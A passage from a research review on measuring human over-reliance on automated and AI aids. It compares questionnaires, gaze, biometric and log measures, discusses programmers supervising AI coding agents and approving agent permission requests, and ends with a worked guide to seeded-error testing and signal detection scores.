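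Students' descriptions of their own role best predicted who would follow bad advice. Those who had handed over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map apparently knew it and were willing to say so. Reported effort did not predict who would follow bad advice. The effort questions were about trying to track better and respond faster, and someone can try hard to respond fast by pressing whatever the aid recommends.

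The students answered after the session, so those who had been following the aid all along may have remembered doing so and described it accurately. In that case, the question would be a good way to find out what happened, but it might not predict who will over-rely on a system they have not used yet. An employer could still ask it regularly, as long as people did not expect to get into trouble for answering honestly.

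More recent questionnaires also ask about behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a scale by Hou and colleagues (2025) that asks people how they use generative AI to solve problems and sorts their answers into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. The researchers developed it on 800 responses and confirmed its structure on two further sets of 730 and 1,173 responses. Its internal consistency was 0.84, but people can answer consistently and still misreport what they do, and they cannot always say whether they checked the AI's output.

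### The engine fire that pilots remembered

The 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues shows that people's accounts of their own checking can differ greatly from what happened. The cockpit's alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine.

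Although shutting down an engine that might be on fire is arguably the safer mistake, the pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that a fire warning alone would not justify a shutdown. By their own standard, they had accepted a wrong output without enough evidence.

The pilots themselves saw their answers as consistent, because they believed that a warning needs confirmation and 67% of them recalled supporting evidence that had not existed. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots used these false memories to justify the shutdown, and that the same thing happened in a second study published in 2001.

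If the questionnaire had simply asked the pilots whether they had verified the warning, many would probably have said yes and meant it. It would have missed the pilots it was supposed to find. The researchers caught the mistake only because they knew what the instruments had shown.

It is unclear when the false memories formed. Pilots may have misread the instruments at the time because they expected signs of a fire, or filled gaps in their memory later when they had to explain themselves.

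Over-reliance may come from low self-confidence rather than too much trust in the automation. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own grasp of the situation before suspecting a fault in the hardware or software. A questionnaire about trust in the system might not detect this self-doubt.

### Trust and gaze

If trust makes people check automation less, people who report more trust should look at it less often. Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) reviewed 22 articles that related gaze to trust. About half found the expected negative relationship, and the rest found none.

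A split like this could easily arise even if the relationship is real. If the true correlation were −0.35 and every study tested 30 people, only about 48% of the studies would find a statistically significant relationship, even with similar people and systems in each. Null results are also harder to publish, so the true relationship may be weaker than the published record suggests. A relationship that half the studies miss is too weak for gaze measures and trust questionnaires to replace each other.

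Hergeth and colleagues (2016) report one of the clearer positive results. They had 35 people ride in a simulated automated car while doing another task that required them to look away from the road. Participants who trusted the automation more checked on it less often. The other task may have made this difference easier to detect, because each look at the automation took time away from the task. With nothing else to look at, even people who trust the automation completely may watch the road.

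Other experiments have found less looking together with less trust. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes earlier work in which people had to keep a target centred while automation helped them monitor a system. When the target was harder to control, people looked at the automated task less and trusted the automation less. One explanation is that they saw too little of the automation to judge it accurately. If so, looking affects trust, as well as the reverse. The two effects could partly cancel out, so a study might find no correlation between trust and gaze even though each influences the other.

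Sato tested whether people's priorities explained the earlier result. Some participants had to put the tracking task first, while others had to do all the tasks as well as possible. Participants rated the automation's performance lower when all tasks had equal priority, which supports the idea that priorities change how workload affects trust. A trust rating can depend on what else a person has to do, even if the automation works the same way.

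A reanalysis by Yamani et al. used gaze transition entropy (how unpredictably the eyes move between displays) instead of the amount of looking. In a similar flight simulation, people who trusted the automation's performance more moved their eyes more randomly. The reanalysis found no such link for trust in the automation's process or purpose.

This may or may not be a sign of complacency. Trusting people may have stopped scanning systematically, or they may have felt free to look wherever they were needed. Entropy has not reliably separated good monitoring from bad, so a correlation in the opposite direction would have been just as easy to explain. The finding shows that gaze is related to at least one kind of trust, but it does not connect either to missed errors.

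### When the measures disagree

A questionnaire may suggest that a supervisor trusts a system too much even though an eye tracker shows that they check it thoroughly. Both measures can be accurate, because trust is an attitude and doesn't always determine how someone acts. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot completely and still check it because the airline's procedures require it.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up information, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They reported high trust in human experts but relied on them little. Interviews suggested that social factors made students more willing to turn to the AI than to an expert, even though they thought the expert knew more. From a trust questionnaire alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that these students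 were in little danger of over-relying on AI.

Questionnaires and behavioural measures also differ in scope. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas reliance has to be assessed case by case. A single trust rating might sum up a person's view of a hundred outputs. If that person misses an error in one of them, they may have been distracted at that moment but checked the other 99 carefully.

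Researchers have to compare both measures with missed errors in the same people to find out which is the better guide to over-reliance. In an invented example, 100 supervisors each review a set of outputs with deliberately inserted errors.

| | Check little | Check thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | 30 people, who miss 60% of errors | 20 people, who miss 20% |
| **Low trust** | 20 people, who miss 60% of errors | 30 people, who miss 20% |

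On average, supervisors with high trust miss 44% of the errors and those with low trust miss 36%. This difference arises only because trusting people are somewhat more likely to check too little. Among people who check equally thoroughly, trust makes no difference, so a record of their checking would make the trust questionnaire redundant for predicting missed errors.

The questionnaire could also predict misses that the click log could not. If everyone opened all the evidence, as nearly everyone did in the later AutoCAMS experiments, a count of checks would not distinguish between people, but trust might still affect how carefully they read it.

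### What questionnaires do well

Behavioural records rarely show why people act as they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of conversations with AI show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who accepts an answer without asking for a source may trust the AI, already know the answer, or plan to check it elsewhere, and the easiest way to find out which is to ask them.

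Questionnaires can also rule out seemingly obvious explanations for over-reliance, such as that people think too highly of the aid. Skitka's students reported a lower opinion of the aid than it deserved, so telling them about its limitations would probably not have helped much.

Such answers still need care, because people can be inconsistent even about simple facts. Three of the 40 students who used Skitka's aid reported that it was 100% reliable, but also estimated that it had sometimes missed events and given wrong directives. Comparing a person's answers can reveal such contradictions, but not a false memory that is consistent with their other answers.

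Questionnaires are also cheap to run. Three questions take less than a minute, need no equipment and work equally well for a pilot, a radiologist or an office worker. An organisation could survey thousands of people every month, whereas most of the eye-tracking and physiological studies involved no more than a few dozen. A large survey can detect a change in average trust after a software update, even if it provides little information about any one person. If trust goes up and the software has not improved, the organisation has a reason to pay for a test with seeded errors.

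## Programmers supervising an AI coding agent: the measures compared

Dissanayake and colleagues compared several measures of oversight in the same 36 programmers as they supervised an AI coding agent. They logged what the programmers did, tracked their gaze with smart glasses, recorded heart activity and breathing with a watch, and asked them to rate their own work after each task.

### Three kinds of agent output

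Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. For each one, they read a brief and asked the agent to write a function. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. They could move on only once the code had passed automatic checks. Participants could not see what the checks tested, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

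Every round contained one task of each of these kinds:

- Correct code, which met the requirements and passed the checks.
- A silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks.
- A visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem.

The billing task was to calculate how much each club member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. In the visible-failure version, the agent's code returned an empty result even when there were valid charges. In the silent-defect version, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The table uses made-up amounts to show what three tests of the silent-defect version would produce.

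| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A charge of 30 and a cancelled charge of 20 | 30 | 30 |
| A charge of 30 and a refund of 30 | 0 | 30 |

Only the test with the refund reveals the defect. A programmer who ran the other two tests ten times each would have a lot of activity in the log but learn nothing about refunds. A programmer who read the code closely could find the defect without running any test.

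### What differed between fixed and missed defects

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table compares those 28 tasks with the other 43.

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Own rating of thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in the solution, round 1 (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
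| Confidence in the solution, round 2 (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Participants' confidence ratings were nearly useless for identifying missed defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left the defect in place. After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

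Time on the task had the strongest statistical link with success. Dissanayake and colleagues estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship and a number above 1 means that defects were more likely to be fixed when the measure was higher. The odds ratio was 5.32 for time (plausible range 2.50 to 11.35) and 1.67 for fixation rate (0.87 to 3.22). The second range includes 1, so fixation rate may have no relationship with success.

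Self-rated programming skill also helped somewhat to predict who would fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of theirs, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest that some people missed defects because they couldn't evaluate the code, however hard they tried. The other questions covered workload, thoroughness and confidence. None covered trust in the agent, so the experiment does not show how a trust scale would have compared.

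### Checks that could not have found the defect

The researchers also measured how far each participant's checking went. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. In 40, they examined a risk connected to the requirements, such as what happens to cancelled charges. In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed 26 defects this way, and two more without a targeted check.

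The table uses these counts to show how often participants fixed the defect with and without each kind of check.

| Kind of check | Fixed when participants made it | Fixed when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory one | 28 of 65 (43%) | 0 of 6 |
| A check relevant to the requirements | 26 of 40 (65%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| A check that produced revealing evidence | 26 of 35 (74%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

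Nearly every participant checked something, so the relevance of a check is a far more useful measure than its presence. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. Asking the agent to find its own mistakes looks like verification in the log, but the person may not know what the agent tested or left out.

Participants left 43 defects unfixed, 34 of them because nobody produced the evidence that would have revealed them. For another five, participants had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. For the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it, which is a failure of programming rather than checking.

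This differs from the AutoCAMS experiments, where many of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to refute it. An AutoCAMS operator can click through a small, fixed set of readings with little thought, whereas a programmer has to work out which test would expose a fault they do not yet know about. This makes it harder for a programmer to produce the right evidence without thinking.

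The five cases of unrecognised evidence may be instances of looking without seeing, but a person who misunderstood the refund rule could also look carefully at a total of 30 and think it correct.

Counting checks would also have hidden the improvement between rounds. Participants made an extra check in about 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. But in tasks where they had produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The share of tasks with a relevant check rose from 50% to 63%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

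One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Some of the improvement may therefore come from participants knowing that the experiment contained planted defects, and that part would not carry over to ordinary work.

An employer could not score everyday work for revealing evidence, because that requires knowing what the defect is. Scoring the relevance of checks is more practical, because experts could list a task's main risks beforehand and then see which ones a programmer examines, even if the agent's code turns out to be correct. Such scores would need careful definitions, since two researchers agreed on 75% of the messages and tests they both coded, which were about a quarter of the participants' total.

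### How much of the extra time went on repairs?

Participants who fixed a silent defect spent five minutes longer on the task than those who did not, but some of that time must have gone on the repair, because they had to change the code or ask the agent to, and then rerun the checks. If everyone reviewed the code for 5.8 minutes and the successful participants then spent five minutes on repairs, time would separate the two groups very well but would not measure how carefully either had checked.

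Detection time is easier to estimate from an experiment in which participants did not have to repair anything. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions written by a language model were correct. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a program's result is right. Participants saw each assertion with a function and a description of what the function should do.

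They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average times depended on what they decided.

| | Called it correct | Called it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Assertion was correct** | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| **Assertion was incorrect** | 97 seconds | 123 seconds |

People who caught an incorrect assertion took 27% longer than people who accepted one. In the coding-agent experiment, the difference was 86%. If detection alone had lengthened the coding tasks by 27%, it would account for about a minute and a half of the five-minute difference, and repairs could account for much of the rest. This is a rough estimate at best, because the tasks are so different.

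Even the 27% is not evidence that slow reviewers catch more errors. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it. This takes time, but they usually did it to confirm a suspicion they already had. People who accepted an incorrect assertion took about as long as people who accepted a correct one, much as the AutoCAMS students who missed an error kept to their usual pace.

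The researchers also excluded 18 answers that took less than 20 seconds, because they considered them implausibly rushed. This is reasonable in a study of how people understand code, but those answers might be the clearest examples of over-reliance.

People can take longer to review something without judging it more accurately. Participants took about 94 seconds when an assertion came without an explanation and between 105 and 115 seconds when it came with one, but the explanations did not make their judgements more accurate.

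Comparing times is especially misleading when the tasks differ, as they do in most jobs. Dissanayake and colleagues report how long people spent on each silent-defect task and how often they fixed the defect.

| Task | Average time | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merging class times | 8.7 minutes | 1 of 12 |
| Class attendance | 7.3 minutes | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment status | 7.9 minutes | 4 of 12 |
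| Waiting list | 6.4 minutes | 5 of 11 |
| Merging tags | 10.1 minutes | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | 6.1 minutes | 9 of 12 |

Participants spent the least time on the billing task and did best on it. An employer who looked only at time would have worried about the billing reviews and been content with the class-times reviews, where 11 of 12 defects got through. The researchers accounted for the task in their main comparisons, but an employer who gives everyone different work cannot easily do the same.

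A fairer test would be whether people who spend longer on tasks with correct code also fix more silent defects in other tasks, since the correct code has no errors to find or repair.

### Hard defects and unlucky people

The class-times defect was hard to spot. The function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven, because it used "less than or equal to" where the task required "less than".

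Missing the bug is over-reliance only if adequate checking would have exposed it. A test with two back-to-back classes would have exposed it, but it is unclear how many programmers would think of that test, even if they had written the code themselves. All the participants worked with the agent, so the experiment does not show how many of the misses were due to relying on the agent. To allow that comparison, the AutoCAMS researchers included a group that worked without an aid.

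Kaufman and colleagues' results also leave open why people miss errors in AI-written assertions. One function in their experiment returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion about it failed when the first list contained a repeated item, and only 10% of participants noticed. The researchers suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, but also that finding a flaw may be harder than confirming that something is right. Showing some participants the same assertions under a human author's name would help to separate these explanations.

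The differences in difficulty also make ranking individuals unfair. Each participant in the coding-agent experiment saw only two silent defects. At the average success rates, someone given the class times and attendance defects would fix 0.33 defects, while someone given billing and tags would fix 1.25. The second person would score nearly four times as high without being any better at supervising the agent.

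### Feeling thorough

Ratings of thoroughness distinguished fixed from missed defects better than ratings of confidence did. In a random pair of tasks, one with its defect fixed and one with its defect missed, the first would have the higher thoroughness rating roughly 65% of the time, counting ties as half. This is a modest result, but better than that of any heart or breathing measure.

The ratings were most useful for comparing a person with themselves. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one of them rated it lower than the one they missed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time on their tasks or run the code more often than people who gave themselves low ones. People may use the scale differently, so a manager would learn little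 from comparing two programmers' ratings and more from noticing that a programmer's rating had dropped below their usual level.

Participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, when they already knew whether they had found anything, so the ratings may partly reflect the result. Someone who had just corrected the refund rule had more reason to feel thorough than someone who had looked just as hard and found nothing.

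That does not seem to be the whole explanation. Across all 214 tasks with usable results, including the 72 with correct code, participants rated themselves more thorough when they had spent longer or run the code more often than usual. But these links were weak, and changes in time spent accounted for only about 7% of the changes in the ratings.

Confidence is also difficult to use as a measure, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to checking. Kaufman and colleagues sometimes showed participants an explanation that left out part of what the assertion required. Participants were more confident with such an explanation than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5) but were right slightly less often (54% compared with 63%). Their average confidence was about 4 whether their judgement was right or wrong.

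### Gaze and bodily signals

When Dissanayake and colleagues pooled all the silent-defect tasks, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed one made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded.

Both results can be true. Suppose Anna makes 140 fixations a minute when she misses a defect and 147 when she catches one, while Ben makes 170 and 177. If Anna catches most defects and Ben misses most, success will be associated with a lower rate in the pooled data, even though each of them has a higher rate when they catch a defect. A single cut-off based on the pooled data would therefore flag Ben even when he catches a defect, and would never flag Anna.

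The measures may also have been too broad to detect a lapse. The researchers summarised gaze over whole tasks, counting fixations and measuring how far the eyes jumped between them. These summaries do not show whether a person looked at the line of code that handled refunds. The British mammography experiment had a similar weakness. Gaze on particular lines just before the person accepts the code might be more informative, so the result is evidence only against measuring general eye activity, not against eye tracking as a whole.

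The heart sensor in the smart glasses produced data too noisy to use, which left only the watch. None of the watch's heart or breathing measures reliably distinguished between the three kinds of task, or between defects that participants fixed and those they missed. Arousal fell gradually over the session, probably as participants got used to the laboratory. An average over six or ten minutes could easily miss a brief reaction to a suspicious line, so these results do not rule out that more precise measurements would work. But they suggest that an employer would gain little from asking programmers to wear a watch.

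In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of sensors on students at two universities, who programmed both with and without AI. With AI, one EEG measure was lower during the first task, and participants blinked more during the second. The researchers consider both changes consistent with lower mental engagement, but neither appeared in both tasks. Skin conductance and heart rate variability did not distinguish work with AI from work without it.

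Burelli and colleagues found that skin conductance was related to participants' performance when they worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. If this difference is real, sensors tested on ordinary programming may be of no use when programmers supervise an agent. The researchers scored the quality of the work and did not count missed errors, so their results are more relevant to engagement than to over-reliance.

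### Pauses as effort and as burden

Apart from time, the best behavioural sign in the coding-agent experiment was the share of time spent without typing. This share would be larger for the fixed task in about 82% of random pairs of one fixed and one missed task, assuming the shares follow a bell curve. The researchers examined 21 keyboard and cursor measures, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures.

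Programmers who stop typing may be reading the code, thinking about what could go wrong, or waiting for the agent. Someone who has found a defect and asked the agent to fix it will wait while it works, so some of these pauses probably came after the programmer found the defect. Separating the pauses before the first sign of suspicion from those after it would show how useful they are as a measure.

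Other researchers have treated pauses as a burden on the programmer. According to CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, Guangrui Fan and colleagues had 60 people complete three Python tasks with different kinds of AI assistance or none. They measured "verification load" by combining pauses, failed runs, rewritten code, switches between activities and the time until the first attempt to run the program. Participants worked faster and more accurately with AI and reported a lower workload, but stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and verification load partly explained the increase.

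Long pauses can help people find defects and also tire them. An employer who took a low verification load as a sign of careful reviewing would therefore be wrong if the reviewer had simply stopped checking. The index also combines failed runs, which may reflect weak programming, with pauses, which may reflect thought. Fan and colleagues designed it to explain fatigue, not missed errors.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they had to understand existing code. The researchers attribute the extra load to the added task of managing the interaction with the AI, in which programmers compare its output with their own understanding of the code. Familiarity with the programming language did not reduce this extra load. A heavier workload can therefore partly reflect active checking. AI tools are designed to make work feel easier, so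 programmers may not notice the extra effort.

### Accepting one line at a time

Many programmers use AI to write less than a whole function at a time. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 students who used a tool that suggested single lines of code, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The researchers sometimes secretly replaced a suggestion with a wrong one, such as a line that subtracted one from a counter when the student needed to add one. A student who accepted the wrong line without immediately changing it failed this "attention check".

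The more often students pressed Tab to accept a suggestion, the more attention checks they failed. The correlation of 0.73 looks far better than anything in the coding-agent experiment, but it is partly built in, because students fail a check by accepting a suggestion. If two students accept 80% and 20% of all suggestions without reading them, they will fail about 80% and 20% of the checks, so the correlation would be high even though neither paid any attention. Comparing how often each student accepts good suggestions with how often they accept planted errors would avoid this problem.

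The time students waited before responding to a suggestion is not tied to the outcome in this way, and it predicted much less. Students who waited longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation (−0.26, with 55 people) narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also tended to produce slightly worse programs. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a short wait can reflect expertise, since an experienced programmer may recognise a bad suggestion at once.

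Students who ran their programs more often tended to fail more attention checks. They may have accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes, which can be sensible when a mistake is easy to undo. These students would look careless if judged only at the moment of acceptance, although they may have caught the error a minute later. Their final programs offer some support for this explanation, because students who failed more attention checks had only slightly worse results (−0.17).

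### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents can also delete files, install software and send data elsewhere. Many of them ask for permission first, which gives companies a large record of what people approve. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

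The approval rate alone cannot show over-reliance, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which might mean that they read plans more carefully than commands. But a person can also reject a good plan because they have changed their mind about what they want.

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test on 1,053 professional testers, hired for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

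This is strong evidence that permission requests provide little protection, at least in these conditions. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, so people may be more careful at work. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline over the session, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so the careless testers may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the test measures how a group performs and provides very little evidence about any one person.

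Anthropic ran the same commands through an automatic check that it was about to make the default in its product, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers had refused six of the 116 that it let through, so a human approver placed behind the check would have caught about 5% of what it missed. The company had an interest in this result. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the testers or the check would have blocked a harmless one.

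Programmers appear more attentive in surveys. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70% of the software practitioners surveyed reported paying close attention to permission requests, while 25% said their attention was limited or had declined. These were different people from the testers, and some of them may be as careful as they claim. But a group in which 70% paid close attention and only 14% refused a clearly dangerous command would be very unusual.

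Answers about reviewing finished code also need careful interpretation. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 51% of respondents who had reviewed code by both people and AI said they examined the AI's code more strictly. They did not report using significantly more methods to check it, but they did report giving less weight to trust and to the author's explanation, which may be what they meant by being stricter. These answers don't show whether they find more of the mistakes.

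Approval records also leave out everything that users have authorised in advance. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests switched off. A user who has exempted all routine commands will see only the unusual ones, and may therefore refuse a larger share of requests than a user who reviews every command. The first user's record would look more careful, although far more of the agent's work goes unseen.

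Experienced users may also supervise differently. Notes on another Anthropic study at jc-aiwiki report that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking roughly 20% of the time, while people with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Over a similar range of experience, the rate at which people interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something seems unusual.

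That may be a better use of attention than approving hundreds of harmless commands. Careful people may also be more likely to keep using the agent for 750 sessions, or experienced users may give it harder work, which goes wrong more often. An interruption shows that the person was watching at that moment. But people can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and the record omits the problems they missed.

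## Designing a measurement that supports a conclusion

Records of approvals and interruptions leave out the errors that nobody noticed. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, an organisation has to plant some. It also has to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

### Telling good outputs from bad

Suppose two reviewers each catch 40% of the seeded errors, but Reviewer A flags 2% of correct outputs and Reviewer B flags 25%. Signal detection theory describes the difference with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion (c) is how much evidence of a problem they need before they reject an output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

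If H is the share of wrong outputs a person rejects and F is the share of correct outputs they reject, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Reviewer A, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(2%) is −2.05, so d′ is 1.80 and c is 1.15.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 40% | 40% |
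| Correct outputs wrongly flagged | 2% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.15 | 0.46 |

Reviewer A can tell good outputs from bad but accepts too many of the bad ones. If A flagged 25% of correct outputs, as B does, A would catch about 87% of errors. Reviewer B can barely tell good outputs from bad, and would catch only about 5% of errors at A's false-alarm rate. A would improve with a reason to be more suspicious, but B needs training, better evidence or a different job.

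Whether A accepts too readily depends on how harmful a missed error is relative to a false alarm. If 5% of outputs are wrong, A's criterion is best when a missed error is about 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful, A should lower the criterion to about zero, and would then catch 82% of errors and flag 19% of correct outputs.

The same distinction applies when an organisation changes what reviewers see. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review recommendations, sets out two competing predictions about longer accounts of how a recommendation was reached. Longer accounts could make errors harder to spot, which would lower sensitivity, or arouse suspicion, which would shift the criterion. In the word task that Benk and Miller used, people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.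 Teaching reviewers more about their subject may therefore not make them less ready to accept recommendations.

Signal detection measures cannot, however, show whether a reviewer missed errors because they left outputs unread. A reviewer who checks 40% of outputs perfectly and approves the rest unread catches 40% of errors with almost no false alarms. On these measures, the reviewer would appear sensitive but too ready to accept, much like Reviewer A. Telling them to be more suspicious of what they read would not help, because they are not reading most of it. A log of which outputs they opened would show how many they had approved unread.

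The formulas also give no finite score when a reviewer makes no false alarms or catches every error, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of trials. The result then depends on the length of the test, so only scores from tests of the same length are comparable. For example, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags none of 20 correct outputs gets a d′ of 1.71, but one who catches the same share and wrongly flags none of 200 gets 2.55.

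### How many errors to plant

If a reviewer's true catch rate is 50%, a test with 20 seeded errors will usually give a rate between 28% and 72%. With 100 seeded errors, the range narrows to 40–60%. If one reviewer truly catches 60% of errors and another 40%, the worse reviewer will still match or beat the better one about 13% of the time when each is tested on 20 errors.

Small tests also make every other measure look worse than it is. The last column of the table shows this effect on a measure whose true correlation with people's ability to catch errors is 0.50, assuming that catch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people.

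| Seeded errors per person | Margin of error for one person's catch rate | Correlation a study would find on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Too few to be useful | 0.20 |
| 20 | ±22 points | 0.41 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 0.46 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 0.48 |

Many experiments give each person only one or two seeded errors. If eye-tracking or questionnaire measures correlate weakly with over-reliance in such an experiment, the measures may be poor, or the test of over-reliance may just be too short.

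In a workplace, measuring one reviewer precisely can take months. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, one of them with a seeded error, sees about 20 seeded errors in a month and 100 in five months, by which time the AI may have changed. A team of 30 reviewers produces 600 results in a month, enough to estimate the team's average detection rate to within about four percentage points. But if all 30 see the same 20 errors, the result may depend more on those errors than on the team, so the errors should vary between reviewers.

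A test also needs a comparison with people working without the AI. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, but so did 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

### Adding the other measures

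Clicks, review times, gaze and bodily signals are more informative when researchers compare each person's behaviour and responses with what is usual for that person. If one reviewer usually takes 90 seconds over a standard contract and another takes 40, a 45-second review is unusually fast for the first and normal for the second.

A personal baseline can hide a problem, because someone who has never checked properly will always look normal by their own standard. The baseline period therefore needs seeded errors too. The baseline should also stay fixed unless the work changes. If the software recalculates it every week, a reviewer who slowly stops checking will never depart far from it.

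Researchers should also focus on what reviewers do once they reach the relevant evidence. Suppose an AI summary states that a patient has no allergies, but the third page of the medical record lists a penicillin allergy. The reviewer reaches that page after 50 seconds and approves the summary eight seconds later. A researcher should compare what the reviewer does in those eight seconds with what the same reviewer does after reaching the third page of a record that agrees with its summary.

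The researcher should use a fixed-length window, such as the first five seconds after the evidence appears. Otherwise, reviewers who spot the error will have longer windows because they stop to investigate or repair it. A shorter window also leaves less time for unrelated events to affect pupil size or skin conductance.

A question right after the decision can help explain a miss, as in the AutoCAMS follow-up. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with excessive deference. Someone who looks at the evidence without becoming aware of it fits neither description well.

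Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. A study should therefore record how much time people had. If nobody could have read the medical record in the time allowed, the result reflects staffing rather than over-reliance.

Finally, a measure has to work on people who played no part in developing it. Researchers can choose a cut-off using one group of reviewers and then test it, unchanged, on another. As with the AutoCAMS checking score, the measurements should be taken while people review correct outputs, before they meet the seeded errors. To find out whether an eye tracker is worth buying, researchers can test whether questionnaire and gaze data together predict the new group's misses better than the questionnaire alone.

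### Why most warnings would be wrong

An employer might want software that warns of a lapse as it happens. Suppose reviewers check inadequately in 5% of reviews, and an alarm detects 70% of these lapses but also goes off in 20% of adequate reviews. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 reviews.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Adequate review | 190 | 760 | 950 |
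| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 warnings, or about 16%, would be right. For half the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to below 4%. A careful reviewer who handles 50 outputs a day would get about ten false warnings a day, and would probably learn to ignore them.

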